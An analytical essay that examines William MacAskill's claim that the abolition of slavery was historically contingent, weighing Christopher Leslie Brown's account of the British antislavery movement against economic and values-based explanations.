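# Was the abolition of slavery contingent? MacAskill's argument and the historians

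## What MacAskill claims about the end of slavery

William MacAskill is a Scottish philosopher at the University of Oxford and a founder of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), a book for general readers, he defends longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is one of the main moral tasks of the present. The third chapter is about moral change, and its longest example is the abolition of slavery. MacAskill argues that abolition need not have happened, and that the world could have reached its present level of technology with slavery still legal and widespread.

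Slavery probably became common only after people settled down to farm. MacAskill gathers rough estimates in the *End Notes* to *What We Owe the Future* that enslaved people made up 10 to 20 percent of the population in many agricultural societies, and as much as a third in Korea at times during the second millennium. Governments made slavery illegal one after another during the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Historians have argued for generations about whether abolition was inevitable. Eric Williams, writing in 1944, traced British abolition to economic change. Christopher Leslie Brown, whose *Moral Capital* (2006) is MacAskill's main historical source, called the British antislavery movement a historical accident.

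MacAskill defines slavery broadly as any economic arrangement that leaves people so unfree that others treat them as property in significant ways, whether or not the law recognises it. His definition excludes serfdom and indentured servitude.

### Why a longtermist studies abolition

The case for longtermism requires that future people matter, that there may be a great many of them, and that someone alive now can make their lives better in a way that lasts. MacAskill sees two ways to do this: preventing human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and improving the values that guide whatever civilisation survives.

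One objection to the second route is that societies may end up with much the same moral views wherever they start, because the better arguments win or because economic forces push them the same way. A campaigner who changed her society's values would then only have sped up a change that was coming anyway. MacAskill responds by looking at how today's values came about, and he covers slavery in the most depth. He explained why in August 2022 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he cofounded. Abolition is the most important moral change he knows of, and he thinks the case that it could have gone the other way is much stronger than people expect.

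The historian Wyman-McCarthy (2023) observes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that MacAskill cares less about how the antislavery movement won than about why there was one at all, which is an unusual emphasis.

### Significance, persistence, contingency

MacAskill judges an event's long-run importance by three factors, which he worked out with the researcher Aron Vallinder and which the philosopher Teruji Thomas developed further. Significance is the average value, per unit of time, of the state of affairs the event brings about. Persistence is how long that state lasts. Contingency concerns what would have happened without the event. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder 2022) introduces it as a way of asking how much of a feature's value one can credit to a particular decision or other originating event.

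Two examples from *What We Owe the Future* show why the third factor, contingency, is needed. Hunters in the Americas probably killed off the glyptodonts, large armoured relatives of the armadillo, about 12,000 years ago. The loss is permanent, so its persistence is very high. But its contingency is low, because MacAskill guesses that a later band would have eaten the last glyptodonts if those hunters had spared them. *Jane Eyre*, by contrast, is highly contingent, because nobody else would have written it if Charlotte Brontë had not.

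The philosopher Plant (2023) explains in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, a review of the book, that the three factors are multiplied together. Contingency therefore has to be a fraction, and MacAskill and colleagues define it as the share of a state's duration that is attributable to the event. Suppose a reform lasts 1,000 years, and without the reformers it would have come 100 years later and ended at the same date. The reformers are responsible for 100 of the 1,000 years, so the contingency of the reform is 100/1,000, or 0.1. With a delay of only 20 years, it would be 0.02. If nobody else would have brought about the reform at any point in the 1,000 years, the contingency is 1.

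Put in symbols, with *s* for significance, *T* for the years the reform lasts and *d* for the years of delay without the reformers, the value to credit to them is

*s* × *T* × (*d*/*T*) = *s* × *d*.

The duration *T* cancels out, so however long a world without slavery lasts, the abolitionists' share of the credit depends only on *d*, the number of years of slavery they prevented. Abolition scores very high on significance and may score very high on persistence too, but for a longtermist neither matters much if slavery would soon have ended anyway, because *d* would then be small.

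Nobody knows *d*, so contingency has to be estimated as an expected value. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that abolition would have come 20 years late and that it would not have come at all in the 1,000 years. Her expected contingency is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.51, and nearly all of it comes from the second possibility. If she gives that possibility only a one-in-ten chance, the figure is still about 0.12, six times that for a certain 20-year delay. For abolition to be important on his test, MacAskill therefore needs to show only a fair chance that slavery would have lasted many more centuries, not that it probably would have.

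### Electricity and neckties

MacAskill introduces the problem of telling whether a moral change was contingent with two things that spread across the world. Once people had the idea of using electricity, its adoption was more or less inevitable because it is so useful. Neckties, an example he took from the writer Scott Alexander, became standard business dress almost everywhere, but some other garment could have signalled respectability instead.

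An observer who saw only that both practices had become nearly universal could not tell which one had been bound to spread. Abolition presents the same difficulty. Nearly every state now outlaws slavery, but this does not show that humanity has converged on the right answer, because abolition spread around the world in what was essentially a single wave. If several isolated societies had industrialised separately and each given up slavery for its own reasons, that would be good evidence that abolition, like the adoption of electricity, was bound to happen. That evidence does not exist, because history ran only once and the societies were in contact.

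MacAskill thinks some values are less contingent than others. A society that placed no value on looking after its children would not do well for long, so one should expect that value everywhere. He considers attitudes to eating animals much more contingent, since most of the world's vegetarians live in India, for reasons that go back to religious tradition. He explains the difference with a picture from evolutionary biology. If cultures climb towards whatever works best for them, there may be one peak or several. With several, a society can settle on a peak where slavery is accepted and stay there. With one, abolition would come eventually, but MacAskill points out that contingency can still be high if the climb is slow enough. A critic who wants to show that abolition was not contingent therefore has to say when it would have come, as well as show that it would have come eventually.

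In an interview with 80,000 Hours before *What We Owe the Future* came out, MacAskill said that by "contingent" he means that something could plausibly have gone another way, not that it was an accident. His light-hearted example is the tune of "Happy Birthday", which is awkward to sing but is now sung in almost every major language. A change can have deep, understandable causes and still be contingent, if those causes might easily have been absent. Brown seems to agree. According to the book, he took back the word "accident" in conversation with MacAskill, on the grounds that abolition had many causes and was not a random event.

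### How strong the claim is

MacAskill first heard the idea from Anton Howes, a historian who advised him on case studies from the early stages of the book. Howes said that without the particular campaign that occurred, which began mainly among the Quakers of Pennsylvania and then spread to Britain, abolition would have taken decades or centuries longer, or might never have come. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he found this "just wild" when he heard it. He was intrigued, read into the subject, and came to think it "a non-crazy claim".

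This is a modest verdict, and his grounds for it were modest too. He had found the usual arguments for inevitability bad, and he had come to distrust his first reaction because people tend to imagine others as morally more like themselves than they are. He also granted that anyone judging such a counterfactual is working from one data point. Howes's "decades, centuries or never" covers very different claims. On a 1,000-year horizon, a delay of 30 years means a contingency of 0.03, a delay of 300 years means 0.3, and "never" means 1. Evidence for a 30-year delay is therefore not evidence that abolition would never have happened.

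In the chapter, MacAskill concludes that we should be "open to" the idea that abolition was contingent. He rejects the view that economic forces made it inevitable, but says there is merit both in Brown's view and in the rival view that a broad drift towards liberal ideas made abolition very likely. He told 80,000 Hours in August 2022 that we should not be very confident that a society with today's technology would have banned slavery. "Maybe one thinks it's 50/50," he said, adding that one might even think slavery more likely than not to have survived. He was describing odds that a reasonable person could hold rather than making a forecast.

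MacAskill states his claim most precisely in a note to *What We Owe the Future*. He supposes that history is rerun many times, each time until the world reaches today's level of technology. He thinks it more likely than not that at least 1 percent of the world's people would be enslaved in between ten and ninety of those reruns. Read as percentages, that is a wide range, which excludes little besides near-certainty in either direction.

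Another of MacAskill's notes gives a figure of 40.3 million people in forced labour or forced marriage today, about 0.5 percent of the world's population. His definition of slavery includes people whom others illegally treat as property, so a rerun of history could pass his 1 percent threshold with roughly twice the present amount of illegal bondage and no slave markets. At the end of the chapter, however, he raises the possibility of a modern world with widespread, legal slavery. That prospect is far more alarming, and his odds of passing the 1 percent threshold do not quite measure its likelihood.

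In the August interview, MacAskill goes further and suggests that even if liberalism made abolition likely, the world did not need liberalism to industrialise. He thinks China or another country would have developed modern technology without the liberal culture of the Protestant West, perhaps a little later and with quite different moral views. He presents this as a guess, but if he is right, the liberal explanation only moves the contingency further back in time.

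### Four events, each of which might have gone otherwise

"The abolition of slavery" refers to a long series of events, and the claim that it was contingent means something different at each stage.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1688 | Quakers in Germantown, near Philadelphia, issue a petition against slavery |
| 1787 | Campaigners in London found a national movement against the slave trade |
| 1794 | Revolutionary France decrees the end of slavery but enforces the decree in only some colonies; Napoleon reverses it eight years later |
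| 1807 | Britain bans the slave trade |
| 1833 | Britain enacts emancipation for most of its empire |
| 1848 | France abolishes slavery for good |
| 1865 | The United States abolishes slavery, except as punishment for crime |
| 1909 | China abolishes slavery for good |
| 1942 | Ethiopia abolishes slavery |
| 1962 | Saudi Arabia and Yemen abolish slavery |
| 1980 | Mauritania abolishes slavery, though it makes owning people a crime only in 2007 |

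In MacAskill's account, the first thing that might not have happened is the rise of an organised antislavery movement. The London campaign began ninety-nine years after the Germantown petition, and many people in between held that slavery was wrong. Benjamin Lay, a Quaker who had seen the plantations of Barbados, used theatrical protests to shame his fellow Quakers into giving up their slaves. For most of that century, though, Britain had antislavery sentiment but no organised movement, and that could conceivably have continued.

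An abolition movement can also form and still fail. Wyman-McCarthy notes that the conservative reaction to the French Revolution halted the British campaign for a time, before it recovered and Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. The ban did not free people who were already enslaved, and emancipation in 1833 took a separate campaign. The historian Michael Taylor told MacAskill that emancipation could have come decades later. Decades more of slavery would have been terrible, but on the three-factor test such a delay is a small contingency for a change that may last a thousand years.

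Worldwide abolition was the last stage and took the longest. Mauritania abolished slavery 147 years after the British Parliament did. *What We Owe the Future* estimates that about a fifth of Ethiopia's people were still enslaved in the 1930s, and that Saudi Arabia had between 15,000 and 30,000 slaves around the time it abolished slavery. MacAskill thinks some countries would plausibly have kept slavery even longer with less foreign pressure. Bans have also been reversed, as happened under Napoleon. In China, the minister Wang Mang abolished slavery in AD 17 to weaken the landowning families, but it later returned.

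Different people also mattered at different stages. Wyman-McCarthy points out that the British movement was largely, though not only, the work of white Britons, whereas many more groups helped destroy slavery, above all enslaved and formerly enslaved people in the Americas. A critic on the academic blog Crooked Timber, in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, complains that MacAskill singles out Lay, never mentions Toussaint Louverture, who led the revolution in Haiti, and treats slave revolts mainly as triggers for moral change elsewhere. The notes partly support this, since MacAskill credits the risings in Haiti, Demerara and Jamaica with advancing the abolitionist cause in Great Britain. Someone who gave the rebels a larger and more independent part might well agree with him that abolition was contingent but disagree about what it depended on.

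MacAskill's conclusion about the modern world holds only if worldwide abolition, the last of these events, was not inevitable, but Brown's evidence concerns the first, the appearance of a movement in Britain in the 1780s.

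## How the British movement began, according to Christopher Leslie Brown

Christopher Leslie Brown teaches the history of the British Empire at Columbia University. In *Moral Capital* (2006), which won the Frederick Douglass Book Prize, he examines why a group of people in Britain set out in the late 1780s to end their own country's slave trade, when nobody had organised a national campaign against it before. In the Revolution 250 Podcast's episode on the book, Brown said that his task, in what he called the crudest terms, was to make sense of why white people in Britain decided that Black people in the colonies were worth worrying about. This is a much narrower subject than Black people's own opposition to slavery.

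### Why disapproval was not enough

Brown thinks people had always been able to see that slavery was wrong, so that insight alone would not explain why the movement began. He told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that Roman and medieval lawyers considered slavery against nature but accepted it as a human convention. Aristotle argued that some people were slaves by nature, and Brown takes such defences as a sign that somebody had been questioning slavery. In the sixteenth century the friar Bartolomé de las Casas challenged the Spanish Crown's right to enslave the peoples it had conquered in the Americas, but he was attacking a particular practice. Brown knows of no movement before the eighteenth century that aimed to abolish slavery everywhere.

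Even having been enslaved did not always turn people against slavery. Brown mentions some slave-trading princes from what is now Nigeria who were captured and shipped to the Americas. They got home by way of England and went back to trading slaves.

He compares this with ordinary life today. On winter mornings in New York he walks past homeless people lying on warm grates, thinks that it should not be this way, and goes on to his office. He also eats a lot of meat, though he considers this ethically indefensible. He says people in 200 years will be mistaken if they suppose that meat-eaters did not understand what they were doing: "We know exactly what we're doing." Brown therefore sees disapproval without action as normal, and thinks the rare cases in which people organise and act are the ones that need explaining.

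If Brown is right, the spread of antislavery sentiment in the mid-eighteenth century is not evidence that a movement was coming. European thinkers had discussed natural rights for centuries without extending them to enslaved Africans. Malachy Postlethwayt and Maurice Morgann even made practical proposals, but neither had a movement behind him. Postlethwayt, an insider at the failing Royal African Company, argued that Britain would earn more by growing sugar and cotton in West Africa than by shipping labourers across the Atlantic. Morgann, writing after the Seven Years' War, wanted to free enslaved people, arm them and settle them as British colonists around the Gulf of Mexico, where European settlers hesitated to go.

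In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, Brown says he was more sceptical about the influence of ideas when he wrote the book than he is now. Lawyers had long justified slavery as a merciful substitute for killing captives in a just war, but by the middle of the eighteenth century critics were treating this as a convenient fiction. People had also come to view strong emotion more favourably. Brown believes that both changes deepened an existing dislike of slavery. This weakens the case for contingency a little, because a broad shift in ideas is harder to undo than a single political quarrel.

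### A quarrel over who was to blame

The quarrel Brown has in mind led to the American Revolution. Claiming the rights of Englishmen did little to help colonists who objected to Parliament's taxes, because Parliament was sovereign under the British constitution, so they appealed to natural rights instead. Anthony Benezet, a Quaker schoolteacher in Philadelphia, used this argument to ask about the natural rights of enslaved people. British writers meanwhile mocked the colonists as slaveholders who talked about liberty. The colonists replied that America would have no slaves if British ships had not brought them.

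Brown says the exchange had a schoolyard quality, and he stresses that neither side was proposing to free anybody. Still, the accusations changed how people saw slavery. Most had assumed it was just how the world worked, but now each side described it as the other's choice. The accusations also treated keeping slaves as a sign of bad character, so people could show good character by opposing slavery.

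The Somerset case of 1772 heightened the contrast. Granville Sharp, a clerk in the government office responsible for munitions, had set out to show that nobody could lawfully hold slaves in England. The court ruled that a slaveholder could not ship a slave out of the country, and many people took this to mean that English law did not recognise slavery. Britons could now describe slavery as an American vice, which was useful to them at the time.

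After Britain lost the war, according to Brown, members of the British elite spent a couple of years asking what had gone wrong with the empire. Only a minority thought the answer had anything to do with slavery, but people who already had doubts about the slave trade could now raise questions that nobody had really asked before. Brown admits that this mood is very hard to document. That is a weak point in his argument, because he relies on it to connect a war of words in the 1770s with a campaign in 1787.

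The "moral capital" of the book's title is the good standing that people earn by doing right and can then use for other purposes. An opponent of slavery could use it to win a hearing for religious reform, or to show that Britain deserved to rule an empire even after losing much of it. A contributor to *History Today*'s debate *'Slavery had gone unchallenged for two centuries'* likewise attributes public support for the campaign to its promise of national renewal.

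Most Britons could gain this standing easily. Brown imagines a canvasser taking a petition against slavery around Nottingham. Hardly anyone there owned slaves, so signing required no sacrifice and felt virtuous. Hundreds of thousands of people signed such petitions. Brown does not think they were insincere. He says that wanting to think well of oneself can lead to all sorts of good actions.

### Who organised, and what else they wanted

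Quakers had been arguing about slavery among themselves since the 1680s, though many owned or traded slaves. Slavery was hard to reconcile with their pacifism and their distrust of wealth, and they had no priesthood that could silence dissenters. In the mid-eighteenth century, many Quakers feared that they had become less devout than their grandparents, and reformers proposed rejecting slavery as a way to recover what set Quakers apart. By the 1770s, a Quaker who refused to give up slaves could no longer remain a member.

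Geography also helped antislavery Quakers in the northern colonies. Enslaved people there were usually 5 to 10 percent of the population and did the same kinds of work as poor whites, so a Quaker in Pennsylvania could question slavery without threatening the whole social order. In Barbados, where sugar planting depended on slavery, the few Quakers who objected made no progress.

All this concerned how Quakers themselves should live. Benezet took the argument to the wider public, in pamphlets that other antislavery writers used as a model for two decades. English Quakers praised the Americans' stand, which required little of them, but at first refused to lobby Parliament because they did not want to attract attention. After the war they changed their minds, and in 1783 they petitioned Parliament against the slave trade. Nine of the twelve founders of the London committee of 1787 were Quakers.

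The Evangelicals, members of the Church of England who wanted a more heartfelt religion, came to the issue differently. James Ramsay, a clergyman and doctor, had spent about two decades in the Caribbean and had owned slaves. He began by asking planters to treat the people they owned more humanely and to take an interest in their souls. The planters' indifference gradually made him a critic of the whole colonial system. Back in England, he influenced a circle that met at Barham Court, a country house in Kent, and included the playwright Hannah More and the politician William Wilberforce. They feared that Britain was becoming too secular, and saw antislavery as a way to bring religion into public life without putting people off. They liked to compare their village to Runnymede, the meadow where King John agreed to Magna Carta.

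Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved and had bought his freedom, was also present for the early decisions, and his autobiography was crucial to the young movement. Brown notes, however, that the white abolitionists took little interest in what Black people wanted. Nearly all expected freed people to keep working much as before.

Thomas Clarkson was still in his twenties when he took up the cause. Brown regards him as the first person to think there should be a national public movement against the slave trade, and as the most important abolitionist in England from beginning to end. Clarkson was also looking for a way to make his name. Brown thinks this is typical of people who start movements, since they have to believe they can do what others cannot. In his view, every abolitionist except Benezet had some other purpose that mattered at least as much as ending slavery.

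These mixed motives made the movement contingent on several unrelated concerns coming together in the same few years, but they also gave it more than one possible source. Brown says that if there had been no Quakers, the Evangelicals' frustration with planters who kept the gospel from their slaves might have led to antislavery by a different route.

### Taking away the Revolution, or Clarkson

Brown told *Asterisk* that without the American Revolution, slavery would not have become a political issue in the same way. In his view, everyone in the empire except the enslaved benefited from keeping quiet about it, and the silence ended only when the political elite divided over America. In an undivided empire, the slaveholders of Virginia and the Carolinas would have joined those of Jamaica in opposing any interference from London. Brown points out that the Tea Act enraged the colonists even though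 it lowered the duty on tea, and asks how they would have reacted to rules about the treatment of slaves. He grants that some gradual reform was possible, and that Massachusetts might well have outlawed slaveholding on its own.

This is his strongest counterfactual, because he identifies what would have been missing and explains why it mattered. But it assumes that the break with America was avoidable. If the colonies were likely to leave sooner or later, a later quarrel might have set off the same exchange of accusations, delaying the movement rather than preventing it.

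Brown is much less sure about the role of individuals. He says that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, but it would have looked different. He also calls Clarkson essential, which is hard to reconcile with this unless he means essential to the movement as it actually was. Brown believes that small differences can have large effects, and says there is no way to know how things would have gone.

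Brown gave 80,000 Hours two general reasons for calling the movement contingent. It had no precedent and was largely unimaginable beforehand, and it arose from circumstances peculiar to its time. The lack of precedent proves little on its own, because industrialisation had no precedent either and Brown finds it less surprising than abolition. So his case rests mainly on the circumstances, especially the American Revolution.

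Brown thinks that after the Revolution, nobody could any longer treat slavery as a fact of life for which no one was responsible. But in his view the controversy could still have gone several ways, and it did not have to produce a campaign against the slave trade in the 1780s.

### Luck in Parliament

Brown thinks the most unlikely development was that a movement formed at all. Once it had, he thinks, some law against the slave trade or slavery became "far more likely", because each generation would renew the campaign. Yet both of the movement's great victories depended on political changes that had little to do with slavery.

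William Pitt, the prime minister, died in January 1806. The ministry that replaced his included Lord Grenville and Charles James Fox, who had long favoured abolishing the slave trade. They had not come to power for that reason, but abolition was one of the few things on which the new ministers could agree. The ministry lasted about a year, and the ban became law in its final days. Similarly, the Reform Act of 1832 widened the franchise for reasons of domestic politics, but the new Parliament was much more open to the abolitionists than its predecessors and enacted emancipation the following year.

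Brown argues that an antislavery lobby was at work in Britain without a break from 1787 to 1838, ready to use whatever chance came along. If each decade had independently offered a 30 percent chance of a sympathetic Parliament, the lobby would have had an 83 percent chance of at least one in fifty years. On this view, luck affected the timing of the abolitionists' victory more than whether they won. The Reform Act was also part of a long widening of the vote in Western Europe, so something like it would probably have come later if it had failed in 1832.

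The historian Michael Taylor's *The Interest* (2021) shows how much resistance the abolitionists faced. After 1807, more than 700,000 people remained enslaved in the British colonies. According to a summary of the book by the podcast New Books in African American Studies, nearly every leading figure of the British establishment, including the statesmen George Canning and Robert Peel, backed the West India Interest, the planters' and merchants' lobby. A reviewer for *The Times*, quoted by the bookseller xigxag, credits Taylor with showing that a proslavery position stayed respectable, even popular, in British politics until the end. Brown similarly wrote in *Later, Not Now* (2021), an essay in the London Review of Books, that the lobby rarely gets credit for its skill and that slaveowners blocked emancipation schemes for nearly half a century.

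They could also appeal to a principle that mattered to every rich man in Parliament, because freeing the slaves meant taking away legal property. Parliament dealt with this objection by paying the owners £20 million and making most of the freed people work for them for several more years as "apprentices". A Parliament that balked at the cost, or a government friendlier to the planters, could have delayed emancipation. Taylor's evidence supports a delay of that kind, but it does not show that the campaigners would have given up. Brown expects that the conflict would have reached a crisis in Britain in the middle or late nineteenth century anyway.

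The French movement fared badly. Campaigners in Paris founded an abolitionist society in 1788, modelled on London's. When enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, rose in 1791, colonists blamed the society. Its founder, Jacques-Pierre Brissot, was guillotined in 1793 in a struggle between revolutionary factions. After Napoleon restored slavery, many French people associated abolition with bloodshed in the colonies and the Terror at home, and France never had a popular campaign on the British scale. Brown thinks that France gave up its slave trade only under British pressure. In Britain, opposition to slavery had become respectable and even patriotic before the French Revolution, which may be why the campaign there recovered from the reaction of the 1790s.

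### Whether Brown contradicts himself

Brown's statements about abolition do not always refer to the same event, which is why they can seem hard to reconcile. In 2006 he called the appearance of the British movement a "historical accident", a phrase he later took back. When he told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "very unlikely", he was judging the chances of abolition of the slave trade and emancipation from the standpoint of the eighteenth century. That is consistent with his view that success was likely once the movement existed. For example, if a movement had a 10 percent chance of appearing and an 80 percent chance of succeeding once it did, the chance of both would be 8 percent.

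Brown's remark to *Asterisk* concerns today's worldwide consensus against slavery. He denies that this consensus was inevitable, but adds, "I'm not saying that it was unlikely or highly contingent". This is in tension with his statements in the same answer that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force, and that he does not think abolition would have occurred without British backing. If worldwide abolition needed the British movement, it cannot have been more likely than that movement was. The remarks are consistent only if Brown was judging the consensus from a later starting point, such as 1815, when Britain already had a strong antislavery movement and the world's most powerful navy.

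When 80,000 Hours advertised the interview, it went further than Brown did, attributing to him a belief in "very nearby worlds where abolitionism might never have taken off". Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, which is a short delay on a thousand-year horizon. He sets no latest date, so longer delays remain possible, but MacAskill cannot cite him for the view that slavery would probably have lasted many more centuries.

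### What MacAskill made of it

Wyman-McCarthy points out that Brown stresses the contingency of the moment, while MacAskill stresses that of the choices activists made, though both think that moral change needed the right circumstances as well as committed people. Benjamin Lay's career fits Brown's emphasis better, even though MacAskill treats him as the model "moral entrepreneur", someone willing to seem a weirdo for his convictions. Lay had as much conviction as Clarkson, and he helped to change the minds of his fellow Quakers. But he was protesting in the 1730s, before any dispute between Britain and its colonies had made slavery a political issue, and no national campaign followed.

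The philosopher Eric Schliesser, who wrote the critique on Crooked Timber, thinks that relying on Brown has narrowed MacAskill's view of where antislavery ideas came from. He says Brown is rather dismissive of the Puritan minister Richard Baxter and not very interested in Thomas Tryon, a seventeenth-century writer whom Lay greatly admired. As a result, Schliesser argues, MacAskill plays down British antislavery thought that predated Lay or came from outside the Quakers. MacAskill also passes over the later philosophers James Beattie, Joseph Priestley and Adam Smith, though Schliesser thinks Smith almost certainly influenced Wilberforce. Schliesser adds that Lay's theatrical protests had a model in the ancient Cynics.

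This is a fair complaint about a chapter that gives one eccentric Quaker so much of the credit. It is less damaging to Brown, who already holds that antislavery sentiment was common. The earlier critics Schliesser names fit Brown's view, because they condemned slavery without starting a movement. But these writers may have made the public readier to act. If so, the campaign of 1787 had causes older than the American crisis, and someone else could more easily have started a campaign later if that one had not happened.

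## Whether slavery would have ended without that movement

If no campaign against the slave trade had formed in London in 1787, slavery might still have ended because it became unprofitable, because richer and better-educated people turned against it, because liberal ideas made it too hard to defend, or because rebels and armies destroyed it. Anyone who holds one of these views also has to say roughly when slavery would have ended.

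### Profit and decline

The historian Eric Williams gave the classic economic account of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery helped to finance Britain's Industrial Revolution, and that industrialists then turned against slavery because it no longer served them. American independence separated the Caribbean plantations from the mainland colonies and weakened Britain's commitment to protecting West Indian sugar. By 1806–07 the islands were producing too much sugar. Williams thought the abolitionist leaders were determined and skilful, but that they won only because Britain's economic interests had shifted.

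The historian Seymour Drescher attacked this account in *Econocide* (1977), using the same kind of trade statistics as Williams. According to The New York Review of Books, he found that British trade with the West Indies grew sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The islands' share of Britain's overseas trade peaked in the early nineteenth century and began its long decline well after Parliament had abolished the slave trade. Drescher concluded that a mobilised public had forced the government to end a healthy business.

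*Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), by the political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, gives figures that support the same conclusion. British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06. In the thirty-five years after Britain banned the slave trade, sugar output in its West Indian colonies fell by nearly a quarter, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled. The decline therefore followed the ban and cannot have caused it.

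The evidence is less one-sided for emancipation in 1833. Brown told 80,000 Hours that slavery had become less profitable in some colonies, such as Barbados, and that a shrinking part of the British elite was committed to slavery. He knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. But economic decline could still have contributed to emancipation by leaving slaveholders with fewer allies in Parliament.

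MacAskill quotes Brown's judgement that few historians have held to the economic interpretation since *Econocide*, and reports that five specialists broadly agreed: Manisha Sinha, Adam Hochschild, Michael Taylor, David Richardson and Drescher himself. According to the notes to *What We Owe the Future*, Taylor endorsed a slightly different claim, that "ever fewer" historians of slavery hold an explicitly economic view. Hochschild stressed that Williams still deserves credit for showing how slave profits helped to fund early industry. A historian can reject Williams and still think slavery was bound to end for some other reason, so this agreement does not extend to the claim that abolition was contingent.

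*What We Owe the Past*, a critique in *Logos Journal*, accuses MacAskill of making Williams a straw man to deny any link between slavery and capitalism. It also objects that he cites the Marxist historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, when Blackburn describes his own findings as consistent with a strong version of Williams's thesis. MacAskill was repeating a list by the historian David Brion Davis, who named Blackburn among those who reject Williams's explanation of abolition. Both descriptions of Blackburn could be right. His remark comes from a book about how New World slavery developed, and slavery may have helped British industry grow even if Williams was wrong about why it ended.

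Williams's claim that slavery helped to build British industry has lately found new support, according to *Slavery and British Industrialisation*, a review of the debate. Brown considers the connection unsettled and wants a new generation of scholars to re-examine it with the much better data now available. He thinks slave profits played some part in British industrialisation, but notes that the Netherlands also profited from slavery and did not industrialise as Britain did. Even if Williams's claim is right, it does not follow that industry went on to destroy slavery, and only that further claim would threaten MacAskill's argument.

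### What abolition cost Britain

MacAskill also argues that Britain's heavy spending to end slavery and the slave trade would make little sense if both were dying out anyway. His three main figures are not equally well supported.

MacAskill says the price of sugar rose by about 50 percent after emancipation. His source, the economic historian Robert Fogel, gives 48 percent, comparing the first four years of freedom with the last four of slavery. Fogel thinks the main reason was that freed people left the estates in large numbers to grow food on vacant land. But higher sugar duties, which helped fund the planters' compensation, also raised the price, so not all of the increase reflects the loss of slave labour.

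The compensation came to £20 million, which MacAskill puts at 40 percent of the Treasury's annual spending. Kaufmann and Pape's figures for the national debt imply an annual national income of roughly £355 million, so the payment was between 5 and 6 percent of that. Its size reflects the planters' political strength as well as the market value of slaves. The Duke of Wellington had let it be known that the House of Lords would block any bill the West Indians would not accept.

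The third figure is misleading. MacAskill writes that enforcing abolition cost Britain almost 2 percent of its national income every year from 1807 to 1867. Kaufmann and Pape put the naval, diplomatic and legal effort at only 0.05 percent. Most of their total is business that Britain gave up, including 0.55 percent for the slave trade and its supplies and 0.54 percent for lost exports to the West Indies. The total also includes the compensation and the higher price of sugar, which MacAskill lists separately and so counts twice. Kaufmann and Pape give the total as 1.78 percent, though their items add up to 1.95.

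MacAskill compares the burden with modern foreign aid. Rich countries' aid, excluding aid tied to purchases from the donor, averaged 0.23 percent of national income between 1975 and 1996, more than four times the share Britain spent on enforcement. But Britain also gave up a great deal of trade to its rivals, and about 5,000 Britons died in the effort. Some supporters knew abolition would hurt their own business. In 1789, 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade while saying they expected to sell less to Africa as a result.

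There were limits to what the British would pay to oppose slavery. In 1846 Parliament began to equalise the duties on free-grown and slave-grown sugar. Absell's *The Price and Welfare Consequences of the British Sugar Act of 1846* (2025) finds that British consumers gained considerably, and that the gain came from more trade with slave economies. Slavery abroad was therefore still useful to Britain thirteen years after emancipation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it no longer served an economic purpose.

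### Machines

A more cautious economic argument is that although slavery was profitable in the nineteenth century, machines would have made it pointless later. Slaves often did unpleasant, repetitive work whose results were easy to measure, and such work is relatively easy to automate.

MacAskill replies that mechanization would have reduced the number of slaves, but not to zero. Mechanical harvesting became widespread in the American South only after the Second World War, so planters who kept slaves until the machines arrived would have kept them for about eighty years after 1865. Not all slaves worked in fields. In ancient Greece some worked in banks or the civil service, or managed workshops, and in many societies slaves were domestic servants or were kept for sex.

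Brown agrees, and adds that the typical slave in human history was a girl or a child rather than a strong man. Owners have used slaves to display their wealth and have trained captive boys as loyal soldiers. Brown considers it wishful thinking that people who could legally exploit others in these ways would have stopped because farm work no longer required slaves.

The twentieth century gives some support to this view. MacAskill notes that Nazi Germany used about eleven million forced labourers, who at the peak made up a quarter of its workforce, and that Stalin's camps held 8 percent of the Soviet working population in 1946. An industrial economy can evidently use forced labour on a vast scale, but it is less clear whether it would do so for centuries, since neither system lasted thirty years.

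### Wealth, education and values

Even if owners had wanted to keep their slaves, the public might have stopped tolerating slavery. Rob Wiblin raised this argument when he interviewed Brown for 80,000 Hours, after listeners who had read MacAskill sent it in. It draws on the World Values Survey, which polls people in many countries about their beliefs. As countries grow richer and better educated, their people tend to care less about survival and tradition and more about self-expression and individual freedom. Such people might eventually have rejected slavery because it violated their values, even if they gained from it.

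Brown had not seen this research before, and said he put no stock in the argument. The richest nations of eighteenth-century Europe were deeply committed to slavery, as Rome had been. Britain, France and Germany grew very rich around 1900 while colonizing much of Africa and Asia. These examples refute any general law that wealth makes people humane. They are weaker evidence against Wiblin's version, which concerns societies where most people are comfortable and have been to school, unlike Rome or eighteenth-century Britain.

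The survey cannot show how prosperity changes opinion where slavery is legal and familiar, because every country in it had already outlawed slavery. Its first round began in 1981, the year after Mauritania became the last country to abolish slavery.

Brown also suspects that the argument reverses cause and effect. Captains in the Royal Navy could have a sailor whipped 70 or 80 times, and he thinks the reaction against whipping on plantations helped turn people against it at sea. The campaign for women's rights likewise grew out of antislavery. If he is right, some of the values now associated with wealth are partly results of abolition.

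Brown suggested a version of the argument that he finds less implausible, though he does not really believe it. Many supporters of abolition were rich enough to take part in politics but not rich enough to own slaves, and some resented the power that slaveholders enjoyed. As more such people got the vote, slavery would have lost protection. He objects that the United States was both a republic and a slaveholding country.

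Mouhot (2010), in *Past connections and present similarities in slave ownership and fossil fuel usage*, gives industry a more direct role. He argues that steam power changed how people saw labour, that new techniques spread antislavery pamphlets, and that people whose survival was less threatened developed more humane standards. But Brown says that specialists no longer believe in a sudden industrial take-off, so few of the people who signed petitions in the late 1780s can have enjoyed the new comforts. Mouhot's argument is a better reason to expect that a campaign begun fifty or a hundred years later would have found a more receptive public.

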